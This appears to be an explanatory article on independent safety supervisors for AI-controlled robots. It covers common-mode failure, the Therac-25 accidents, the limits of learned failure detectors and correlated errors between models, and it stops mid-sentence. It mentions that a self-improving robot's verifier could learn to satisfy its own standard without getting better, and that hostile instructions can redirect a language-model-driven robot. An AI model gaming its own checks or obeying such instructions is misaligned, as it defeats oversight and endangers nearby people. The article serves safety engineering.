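# Independent safety supervisors for AI-controlled machines and the problem of common-mode failure

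## What a safety supervisor is

A safety supervisor is a separate system that monitors a machine and can limit, replace or stop the commands of its controller, the part that drives the machine in normal operation. In many newer robots and vehicles, the controller is a learned model, a program (usually a neural network) whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The supervisor is usually much simpler. It reads a few sensors, compares the readings with fixed limits, and cuts speed or power when a reading crosses one.

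Developers also train learned models to behave safely. The reason to add a supervisor is that this training can fall short, and a check that exists only inside the model can fail at the same time as the behaviour it should catch.

### One robot, two designs

A warehouse robot might carry shelving at up to 2 metres per second through aisles where people also walk. A neural network drives it, turning camera images into wheel speeds many times a second.

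In the first design, the developers train the network on many scenes with pedestrians until it reliably slows down and steers around people. Nothing else checks it. If the network classifies a crouching worker in dark clothes as a shadow, it sends the motors the command it would send in an empty aisle, and they carry it out.

The second design keeps the same network with the same training and adds a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest object ahead, and a small program that runs on its own processor. When the distance falls below 4 metres, the program caps the speed at 0.5 metres per second, whatever the network commands. Below 2 metres, it cuts the drive power and applies the brakes. It does this without being able to distinguish a person from a pallet and without any information about where the robot is going.

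Each of those two rules is a safety function, meaning one protective task with a stated trigger and response. *Control systems*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the term in much this way for chemical plants. There, a safety function either prevents a hazard from starting or detects its onset and then ends it, limits the damage or brings the plant to a safe state. A safe state is a condition in which the machine can remain with acceptable risk. The warehouse robot can reach one easily by standing still with its brakes on. Some chemical processes are harder to make safe because they need emergency cooling or an injection of inhibitor to stay under control, so switching everything off would make matters worse.

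HSE also counts everything a safety function needs, including the power supply, as part of the safety system. On the robot, that means the scanner, the program, the wiring and the brakes. The battery is also included if the brakes need current to close, but not if springs close them when the current fails.

Plant engineers divide protective devices into trips and interlocks. A trip shuts something down when a reading passes its limit, and normally stays tripped until a person resets it. An interlock blocks a command that would create a hazard, and releases by itself once the condition has cleared. The robot's stop at 2 metres is a trip, and the speed cap works more like an interlock.

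A supervisor can be wrong in two ways. In a missed intervention, it fails to act when it should, for example when a worker steps out from behind a rack, the scanner returns no usable reading, and the robot drives on. In a false intervention, it acts when it should not, for example when a loose sheet of plastic wrap drifts past and the robot brakes hard in an empty aisle. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Raising the stopping limit from 2 metres to 4 would make the robot stop for some people whom the shorter limit misses, but also for every pallet parked near its path.

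### What determinism promises

The supervisor's program is deterministic. Given the same readings and internal state, it produces the same output within a known time, by rules that an engineer can inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for much the same in the systems that protect reactors. Its *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), a draft for public comment, explains "predictable and repeatable" behaviour as the same inputs always producing the same outputs, at times that designers can define in advance.

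A neural network can meet part of this description. Once training ends and its internal numbers are fixed, it too can return the same output for the same image. But it has no set of rules that a person could read and check. The robot's small program takes in a single distance. If the scanner measures up to 10 metres in steps of a millimetre, there are 10,000 possible readings, and an engineer can test all of them in a morning. A camera can produce too many different images for anyone to test them all.

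None of this guarantees that the rule is right. Suppose the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared and needs 1 metre to stop from full speed. The 2-metre limit then leaves a 1-metre margin. On an oily floor, the braking might drop to 0.8 metres per second squared, which increases the stopping distance to 2.5 metres. If someone then steps out of a side aisle 2 metres ahead, the robot hits them even though the program does exactly what its designers wrote.

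Real plants have produced the same kind of failure. *Control*, a chapter of the industrial accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a firefighting water supply with an alarm that sounded if the pressure fell. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. The alarm measured pressure, but the designers had wanted to know whether there was any water. Early robot fences had a similar gap. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese factory. Unhooking the fence around the robot would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over the fence and accidentally started the arm, which crushed him. The interlock could detect an open fence but not a person inside it.

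HSE examined 34 control-system incidents and found that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44 per cent, against 15 per cent for design and implementation (FMLink, *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*). The sample is small, and the analysis, which appears in HSE's *Out of control* (2003), dates from 1995. But the finding agrees with Leveson (2017), who has studied software accidents for decades and holds in *The Therac-25* that almost all of them came from flawed requirements and very few from coding mistakes. A deterministic supervisor therefore removes doubt about what the program will do, but not about whether its designers specified the right thing.

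### Independence as a list of things not shared

The second design helps only to the extent that the scanner and its program keep working when the neural network goes wrong. Listing everything that both the controller and the supervisor depend on is more useful than classifying the supervisor as independent or not. A single fault in any of these shared elements can disable both.

| Shared element | How one fault can disable both | Separation on the warehouse robot |
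|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Glare blinds a camera that feeds both the neural network and the check | The supervisor has its own laser scanner |
| Processor | An overheated chip freezes both programs | The supervisor runs on its own small processor |
| Software | A bug in a common distance routine gives both the same wrong number | Different programmers write the supervisor's code from scratch |
| Power | A sagging battery restarts both computers at once | Springs close the brakes when power fails |
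| Data network | A flood of messages delays driving commands and stop signals alike | A dedicated wire runs from the supervisor to the brakes |
| Designers' assumptions | Both teams took it for granted that people in the aisles stand upright | A separate team works out the hazards for itself |

HSE extends the list to wiring routes, the room housing the equipment, maintenance procedures and the people who carry them out. A technician who miscalibrates one sensor may well miscalibrate the next in the same way. NRC staff single out data links between digital systems, because a fault can spread through them from one system to another and the complexity of the connections makes such hazards hard to find.

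Every supervisor shares something on the list with the system it supervises. The robot's scanner and neural network, for example, are on the same chassis and travel over the same oily floor. HSE therefore asks for protective systems that are "sufficiently independent". Where two systems do share something, it expects the designers to define how they achieve independence and to deal with the failures that sharing allows. Shared assumptions, in the last row of the table, are the hardest to find because, unlike a shared power supply, they do not appear on a wiring diagram.

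A duplicate of the control system does not count as a separate supervisor. HSE's guidance describes identical control processors that monitor each other as extremely vulnerable to common-mode failure. A second copy of the robot's neural network monitoring the first would be vulnerable in the same way, and the two would also share elements specific to learned models, such as training data.

Electropedia, the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines common-cause failures as failures of several items from a single cause, where the items would otherwise count as independent (*common cause failures*, 2015). It defines common-mode failures as failures of different items in the same way, possibly from different causes (*common mode failures*, 2024). Usage is looser than these entries suggest, and "common-mode failure" here means that the controller and supervisor fail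 together from one shared cause. This is close to the nuclear industry's sense of the term, which Electropedia defines as failure in the same manner from a single event or cause (*common mode failure*, 2014).

### Origins in process plants

Safety supervisors come from industries that work with high temperatures, high pressures and toxic chemicals. A chemical reactor has an ordinary control system that keeps the temperature where production needs it by adjusting the flow of heating fluid minute by minute. A separate shutdown system has its own temperature sensor, logic and valve. It does nothing for months, but if the temperature passes a fixed limit, it closes its valve and stops the heating, regardless of what the control system is doing.

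Plant engineers keep the control system and the protective layer separate partly because they have different purposes. HSE notes that companies install process control mainly for economic reasons, and its guidance does not count ordinary control as a safeguard. When engineers estimate the risk of an accident, they should include control system failure among the events that could start it. They may not assume a dangerous failure rate lower than one per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. The separate protective layer must reduce the risk.

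The NRC's licensing criteria for reactors call for protection systems separate enough from control systems that the failure of a shared component does not compromise the protection. The warehouse robot uses machine learning to control a process directly. In its guidance, HSE regards such use of a "learning system" as novel and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks.

### The Therac-25 accidents

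The Therac-25 is the standard warning against giving up the separate safety layer. It was a computer-controlled accelerator for radiation therapy, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the overdoses or related complications. Leveson and Turner (1993) used lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

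The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because the filter that evened out the beam also absorbed much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. The great danger was that the full X-ray current would be switched on without the filter in place.

The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. Its hardware could run without a computer, which was added for convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of these devices and moved many of the checks into software. The program that set up the beam now also checked that the set-up was safe, as in the first design of the warehouse robot.

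In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets and missed any correction that began and ended within that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings, and the screen showed that the beam was ready. Later simulations put the dose at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, against a prescription of 180. The overdose saturated the chambers that measured the dose, so the one measurement that should have revealed it was too low. The console showed an underdose, and the operator pressed the key to continue. Three weeks later, the same sequence killed a second patient at the clinic.

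The accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. A software interlock should have blocked the beam while the turntable was in the position for aligning the patient. The program ran this check only when a counter was not zero. But the counter was a single byte, with a maximum value of 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command during one of these passes. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

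The Therac-20 allows a nearly controlled comparison, because its software contained the same error that caused the fatal Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses and breakers on the Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week when new students were practising on it. The school's physicist, Frank Borger, eventually traced the trips to that error. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, and no patient was harmed.

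The comparison covers the Tyler error but not the Yakima one, and nobody knows which software faults caused the three accidents of 1985. Leveson and Turner also argue against any single explanation. They describe many failings in AECL's conduct, including repeated assurances to hospitals that an overdose was impossible and a 1983 safety analysis that apparently left out the software. Even so, the hardware determined whether the Tyler error could harm a patient.

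After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, a consultant to the clinic advised AECL in September 1985, before anyone had died of an overdose, to fit a device independent of the computer to verify the turntable's position. AECL had still not fitted one when the Yakima accident happened sixteen months later. Leveson and Turner report that the US Food and Drug Administration then concluded that software alone could not assure the machine's safety. The eventual repairs included a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation.

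One programmer wrote the Therac-25's rules by hand, and nothing in the machine was learned from data. Its checks still failed along with the functions they guarded, because both were in one program on one computer. Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Nearly 25 years later, Leveson found that manufacturers of medical devices, aircraft and weapons were still replacing these interlocks with software.

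## How a learned model can fail together with its own safety checks

A machine's controls and safety checks can share even more in a neural network than they did in the Therac-25's single program. Suppose the developers of the warehouse robot leave out the laser scanner and add a safety output to the network instead. Besides setting wheel speeds, the network now estimates the chance that a person is in the robot's path, and the robot stops when the estimate passes 50 per cent. This check is useful only if the estimate is right when the wheel speeds are wrong. Both might be wrong together for at least five reasons, and using a second model for the check adds a sixth.

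### Shared perception

In the simplest case, the network mistakes a crouching worker for a shadow. This mistake keeps the wheel speeds up and the network's estimate that a person is present near zero, so the robot drives on without an alarm. Comparing the two outputs would not reveal the mistake, because they agree.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) surveys how such gaps arise. Some objects belong to no category the model knows. A model trained on Cityscapes, a widely used set of street scenes, has no category for dogs, so it cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road. Other objects belong to a known category but look unlike the training examples, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer is used on people in winter clothes. According to the survey, backup sensors do not solve this problem. Nothing is wrong with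 the image, and a second camera feeding the same kind of model would have the same gap. The robot's laser scanner avoids it only because it uses no categories and treats anything that returns enough light as an obstacle.

When a machine uses a learned model to plan ahead, an earlier error can carry through into its plan. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. The robot's internal record of the scene loses the obstacle's position, so its model predicts a clear path and its planner chooses that path. By the time the obstacle is visible again, delays in carrying out commands may leave too little time to stop.

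Covering part of a camera image can be enough to disrupt a learned model's perception. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. When they covered part of the image with a black rectangle, successes on five simulated tasks fell from 57 in 100 runs to 17, although nothing in the scene had changed. The simulations included no people, so the result shows that the model's perception is fragile but doesn't show whether its failures would endanger anyone.

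### Confidence far from the training data

A network can be very confident under distribution shift, when the situations in use differ from those in training. A safety check that stops the machine when the network's confidence is low may therefore fail to trigger in an unfamiliar scene.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of classifier can be highly confident about inputs far from anything it was trained on. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the network's class scores are linear functions of the input. If an input keeps moving in one direction, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap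 between the highest score and the others almost always grows in proportion to the distance.

When a model chooses between "person" and "no person", the usual formula turns a gap of d between the two scores into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If the gap grows by 2 for each unit of distance from the decision boundary, confidence is 88 per cent at a distance of 1 and 99.995 per cent at a distance of 5. The formula does not take into account that the training data ended long before a distance of 5.

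Camera images cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that this keeps confidence from rising without limit. Hein and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to train networks to give low confidence on inputs far from the training data. This worked well on images and reduced accuracy only slightly. Their proof covers classifiers, so it applies only by analogy to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which output movements.

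Later experiments on robot models also suggest that a model can fail without first becoming less certain. Mahato and Ren gave OpenVLA slightly altered copies of the same image and measured how much its movements varied. If the model became less certain before a failure, the variation should have risen. But variation was higher shortly before a failure than at other moments in only 49.6 per cent of comparisons, when chance would give 50 per cent. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) treats confident failure as a separate category, in which a robot steadily carries out actions that do not solve the task.

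Many researchers therefore compare a new input with the training data directly, which they call out-of-distribution detection. Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger, because a model may handle a strange scene well and get an ordinary one wrong, as Ferreira and colleagues note. The comparison can also become much less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that measured whether a robot model's internal state was closer to past failures or past successes. On a scale where 100 means catching every failure in time without false alarms, the detector scored 71 on familiar tasks and 16 on tasks that needed an unfamiliar skill.

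### Shared internal features

A network's early layers turn an image's pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layers turn the features into outputs. In the warehouse robot, the wheel speeds and the estimate of whether a person is present come from the same features. If the crouching worker and a real shadow produce identical features, every later calculation gives the same result for both. Training only the safety output further cannot restore a difference that the earlier layers have removed.

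Wang and colleagues identify common-mode failure as the particular risk of using one model, or models with shared parts, both to choose actions and to evaluate them. They also explain why a model's features might lose information about a hazard. Training for a task preserves what the task needs, but two situations that are equivalent for the task can differ in something that determines whether an action is safe.

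In practice, the controller and its check rarely use identical features, and the check often still gives some warning. Mahato and Ren fitted a simple statistical probe to one layer of OpenVLA. In runs with the black rectangle, the probe ranked moments shortly before a failure above other moments 97 per cent of the time. When they shifted the camera image instead, without refitting the probe, this fell to 69 per cent. The 97 per cent figure is too high because the runs for fitting and testing shared tasks and starting positions, but the model's internal state did contain a warning signal that was not visible in its movements. A check built on shared features therefore shares some of the controller's errors, and how many depends on how much the scene differs from those used to build the check.

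*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) describes a watchdog that estimates whether a robot arm is still on course to complete its task and steers the arm back if not. One of its three criteria is how closely the current scene resembles the training scenes, as measured by the controller's own visual layers. Ahmed and Begum built the watchdog from about 500 trial runs per task in a digital copy of the workspace. Their assurance is explicitly limited to scenes where objects stay within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of the expected position and the lighting does not hide them. Another criterion relies on a separate program that outlines objects in the image. If that program fails completely, the criterion's score drops to zero and the watchdog becomes more cautious, as a safety check should when part of it fails.

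### Training pressure

Developers often teach safe behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training strengthens those that score well. The score is typically a reward for the task minus a penalty for unsafe acts. Suppose a robot gains 3 points for the time it saves by squeezing past a worker. One time in ten this leads to a near miss, which carries a 10-point penalty. The expected penalty is 1 point, so training favours squeezing past. A much larger penalty would reverse that, but might also teach the robot to avoid every aisle with people in it.

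The usual methods for training vision-language-action models to be safe penalise the expected total cost. This is an average, so many uneventful runs can offset a dangerous one. According to *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026), these methods often leave some violations or make the model too cautious. *VLSA* (2025) also objects that such training usually treats safety as a soft objective rather than a hard constraint.

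Training also needs an estimate of how dangerous each action is, which often comes from another learned model, known as a critic. *SafeDojo* (2026) takes its danger estimates from a model that predicts video of what an action would lead to, and *ShieldVLA* trains its critic on safety scores from a vision-language model. Any critic makes errors, and training favours actions that the critic rates as safe. If ten actions are equally dangerous and the critic's estimates have random errors, the action that looks safest is on average more dangerous than its estimate by about 1.5 standard deviations of those errors, because it is the one whose danger the critic rated lowest. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect in planning, where optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically.

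If the robot then uses the same critic as its safety check, the check will approve the unsafe actions that the critic's errors encouraged. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this problem in robots that update themselves, where a verifier that judged changes to itself could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting any better. They therefore call for an outside evaluator that the robot's training process cannot read, train on or modify.

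### One computer for both

When a shared processor freezes, it stops producing both wheel speeds and estimates, and a robot whose motors hold their last command keeps rolling at 2 metres per second. This can happen with any software, but large models add to the risk because they leave little spare computing time.

In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) measured two vision-language-action models on a fast graphics card. One took 77 milliseconds to produce its next movements and the other took 136, during which the warehouse robot would travel 27 centimetres. Their failure detector added only 1 to 3 milliseconds, but several rival detectors were too slow to run in real time because they make the model generate 32 alternative plans at every step. A slow detector can delay the alarm, and Seligmann and colleagues warn that the added delay can also disturb the robot's control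 and push it into unfamiliar situations, so the check can help cause the failure it should detect.

A check on the model's internal state also gets no new data until the model runs again. In one of the simulations by Podolinsky and colleagues, the model planned eight movements at a time and ran once every 400 milliseconds. At 2 metres per second, a warehouse robot on that schedule would travel 80 centimetres between checks.

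### A second model as the checker

Developers could run the check with a different model on a different computer. This separates the hardware and internal features, but the two models may still make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data in similar ways.

The largest body of evidence comes from language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models with the same architecture or provider had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when architecture and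 provider differed, so the best available checker may make many of the same errors as the controller.

This evidence is only suggestive for robots, because text exam questions differ greatly from camera images and movements. The 60 per cent figure also applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often a checker errs when the controller does, which is the number a developer needs. However, vision-language-action models usually start from general vision-language models, so a controller and a learned checker could easily derive from the same model.

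Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) report a test closer to robotics in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They told each model that its gripper was a simple clamp and asked where to grasp an object that would rotate out of the clamp if held off-centre. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which come from three competing companies, all gave unsafe answers. This is only one example, so it doesn't show how common such shared errors are.

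A learned checker can still help, particularly if it detects a different kind of error. Agia and colleagues paired a statistical test for erratic movements with a vision-language model that checked whether the robot was making progress. Together, the two detected 18 per cent more failures than either did alone.

### How well learned failure detectors work

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents FIPER, one of the more thoroughly tested detectors. FIPER checks for unfamiliar scenes and for indecision in the controller. To recognise unfamiliar scenes, it passes the controller's visual features through two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to match its outputs on successful runs, so the two networks' outputs diverge on scenes unlike those runs. To measure indecision, FIPER has the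 controller generate many possible plans and calculates how much they vary. It raises an alarm only if both measures stay high over several steps.

Across five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair, FIPER flagged 92 per cent of failures but also 35 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 16 per cent of those runs but caught only 72 per cent of failures. Letting either sign alone trigger the alarm, with the same strict type of threshold, caught 98 per cent of failures but flagged 82 per cent of successes.

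Other detectors have similar trouble with false alarms. The OpenVLA probe that ranked moments so well averaged 3.32 warnings per run on undisturbed images. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set several detectors to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and then tested them on new simulated runs. The rate rose to about 7 per cent for a simple counter of steps without progress, and to 26.5 per cent for a detector that used the model's internal features.

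They also tested whether the alarms came in time by restarting the simulator from saved moments to find the last point at which a failing run was still recoverable. Of 66 failures, only 14 had any saved moment from which the robot would probably have succeeded by carrying on, and 33 had one from which a scripted recovery would probably have worked. The median last chance for the scripted recovery came at step 64 of 220, but the progress counter raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

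Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated whether stopping and resetting the robot was worthwhile. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could raise false alarms on only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs before the unnecessary resets outweighed the benefit of catching failures. The calculation weights a reset at ten times an ordinary successful run and leaves out injuries. Where a failure could hurt someone, a developer would accept many more false alarms.

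All these detectors predict whether the robot will complete its task, which is only loosely related to whether it will hurt anyone. A robot can brush past a worker and still deliver its shelf, and dropping a block is usually harmless. Seligmann and colleagues say their detector can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops or ignores an instruction, and that it offers no formal guarantee. They advise against relying on it alone around people.

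### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

Some detectors come with a mathematical guarantee, usually from conformal calibration. For a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, engineers can record 99 successful runs, note the highest alarm score in each, and set the threshold at the 95th score in ascending order. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only the top five are above the threshold. The guarantee holds for any detector, even a bad one. With ten recorded runs, the number that Römer and colleagues had for each real-world task, the method cannot guarantee a rate below one in eleven.

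*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) states the guarantee in its usual form, as a limit on the rate of false alarms in new successful runs. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it, so the guarantee does not ensure that failures are caught. Calibrating a detector to catch failures requires examples of failure, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect.

It also depends on the next run coming from the same conditions as the recorded ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. Distribution shift breaks this assumption in the situations where the controller is most likely to fail. FIPER's stricter threshold was meant to keep false alarms between 1 and 10 per cent, but the rate was 16 per cent in a test that included successful runs with altered objects and positions. The more sensitive threshold, which produced the 92 per cent figure, had no such guarantee.

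Podolinsky and colleagues go further by including failures in the calibration. Their method searches for a threshold that meets two targets, a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught in time. If it finds none, it gives no threshold, which is useful because it avoids certifying a weak detector. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the target. Where it did find a threshold, both targets held every time on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86 per cent of cases, against at most 21 per cent for ordinary conformal thresholds. But the targets were loose, allowing false alarms on 10 to 50 per cent of successful runs, and the results on unfamiliar tasks are empirical, with no mathematical guarantee.

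### The case for safety inside the model

Safety training is still useful. SafeVLA, a method that builds safety constraints into reinforcement learning, became a standard baseline for robot models. Tayal and Nambi improved on it with ShieldVLA, which trains the model to pursue its task in safe regions and concentrate on recovery near unsafe ones. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA cut the total safety cost by 57 per cent on average and raised the task success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA. A supervisor that can only slow or stop the machine cannot improve both safety and usefulness in this way.

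The stronger argument concerns hazards that depend on meaning. A robot that hands a child a bottle of bleach can move slowly, touch nobody and stay within every limit on force and distance. A scanner like the warehouse robot's would not intervene. Recognising the danger requires knowing what bleach is, who is receiving it and what children do with bottles.

Google DeepMind has worked on the safety of its robot models over several generations. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes training a model on questions about physical safety, some based on hospital injury reports. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tested written rules of conduct for robots, and automatic amendments to one set of rules raised the model's agreement with human judgements from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the company's newest robot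 model as an advance in safety too.

Jindal and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, report the most detailed numbers. Given written scenarios, three leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They did worse on tests closer to a robot's work. The best model scored 74 per cent at judging how an action would change the risk. With video in place of text, accuracy was 27 per cent lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent lower for GPT-5. When the models had to point to objects that a robot with stated physical limits could handle safely, they broke those limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent an injury was off by about 0.75 seconds on average, in which time the warehouse robot would travel 1.5 metres.

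Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. Jindal and colleagues found that extra training on reasoning about physical limits produced models that beat every leading model they had tested. The lower scores of smaller, faster versions of the same models may be a more persistent problem, because robots often need a small, fast model on board.

Safety training reduces the number of dangerous actions, but it does not show whether the model's own check will catch those that remain. It may even make them harder for that check to catch. Training can correct the mistakes that developers notice and the critic penalises, so the remaining mistakes will tend to involve hazards that the model does not represent at all. Physical robots also limit how much training is possible. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that trials on real robots are expensive and that unsafe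 exploration has physical consequences, unlike a language model's bad draft. Hostile instructions can also redirect a robot driven by a language model, and the same instructions reach the model's built-in safety behaviour.

The objection to relying on the model alone holds for collisions, crushing and excessive speed, because a simple device can detect these dangers without depending on the model's interpretation of the scene. No such device exists for the bottle of bleach. An independent checker would have to understand the scene, so it would be another learned model, and its errors would correlate with the first model's. It is often better to remove the hazard, for instance by keeping bleach in a cupboard that the robot cannot open. Google DeepMind divides the work similarly in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), where the model reasons about the meaning of a situation before it acts, while separate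 low-level safety systems handle tasks such as avoiding collisions.

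## Calculating the chance that controller and supervisor fail together

Dangerous machines need such a low rate of joint failure between controller and supervisor that measuring it by running the robot and counting failures would take far too long.

### How long testing would take

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. The first failure would take an average of 114,155 years with ten copies running in parallel, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

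Judging the system by its first failure alone would be a poor test, because a design ten times less reliable than required would pass more than half the time. Waiting for three failures would solve this problem, but would take an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies running.

Most robots have less demanding targets. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a machine fails less than once in a given number of hours on average, testers have to run it for about three times that many hours without a failure. For a limit of one failure per 10 million hours, that means about 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots working around the clock could accumulate those hours in about three and a half years, provided that nobody retrained the controller in that time.

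Testing the two parts separately and multiplying their chances of failure would avoid the wait, but this is valid only if the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions of a program that run once a second and vote on the answer. Each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance of a wrong majority in an hour is about one in 100 million. If they are not, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

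Testing cannot settle which answer is right either. If two versions each fail once per 100,000 hours, multiplying their failure rates gives a chance of about one in 10 billion that both fail in any given hour. Suppose the true figure is one in 10 million. A 100-year test would probably still show no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of 1,000.

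### Programs written separately

Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities gives the correct chance of both failing only if the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely. Many engineers once assumed this was true of programs written by people who did not communicate with each other. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

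Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not filter the same mistakes out of all of them.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of a million further tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together in two of them. If the failures had been independent, about 127 tests would have had more than one failure, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

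Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and students at different universities made the same ones. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

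Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one small problem and did not claim that multiple versions were useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misstating what the study had done. Butler and Finelli report that experiments by other researchers confirmed the main result.

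Language models have made the experiment easier to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the screening, and 27 of those never failed in a million tests. Among the others, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, far more than the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points would fit inside a given circle, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

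Writing the programs in different languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs in which the two programs used different languages and each failed at least once, 81 had both programs fail on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and the highest number from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed the many errors that only the worst program made. The remaining 419 failures probably came from the shared geometry mistake, since 419 was also the number of joint failures within each language.

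*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain independence would have brought. When the same model had written all five, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain. Most of the twelve models were small or already dated. However, joint failures were more pronounced on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, and this matters for supervisors whatever the model, because a machine most needs its supervisor in unusual situations.

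### Why some demands defeat everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even when their programmers have no contact. A demand is an occasion when a program must respond correctly. Some demands are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on demand x, if the program is picked at random from all those that programmers might write for the task.

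For any single demand, two programs picked separately both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all demands gives

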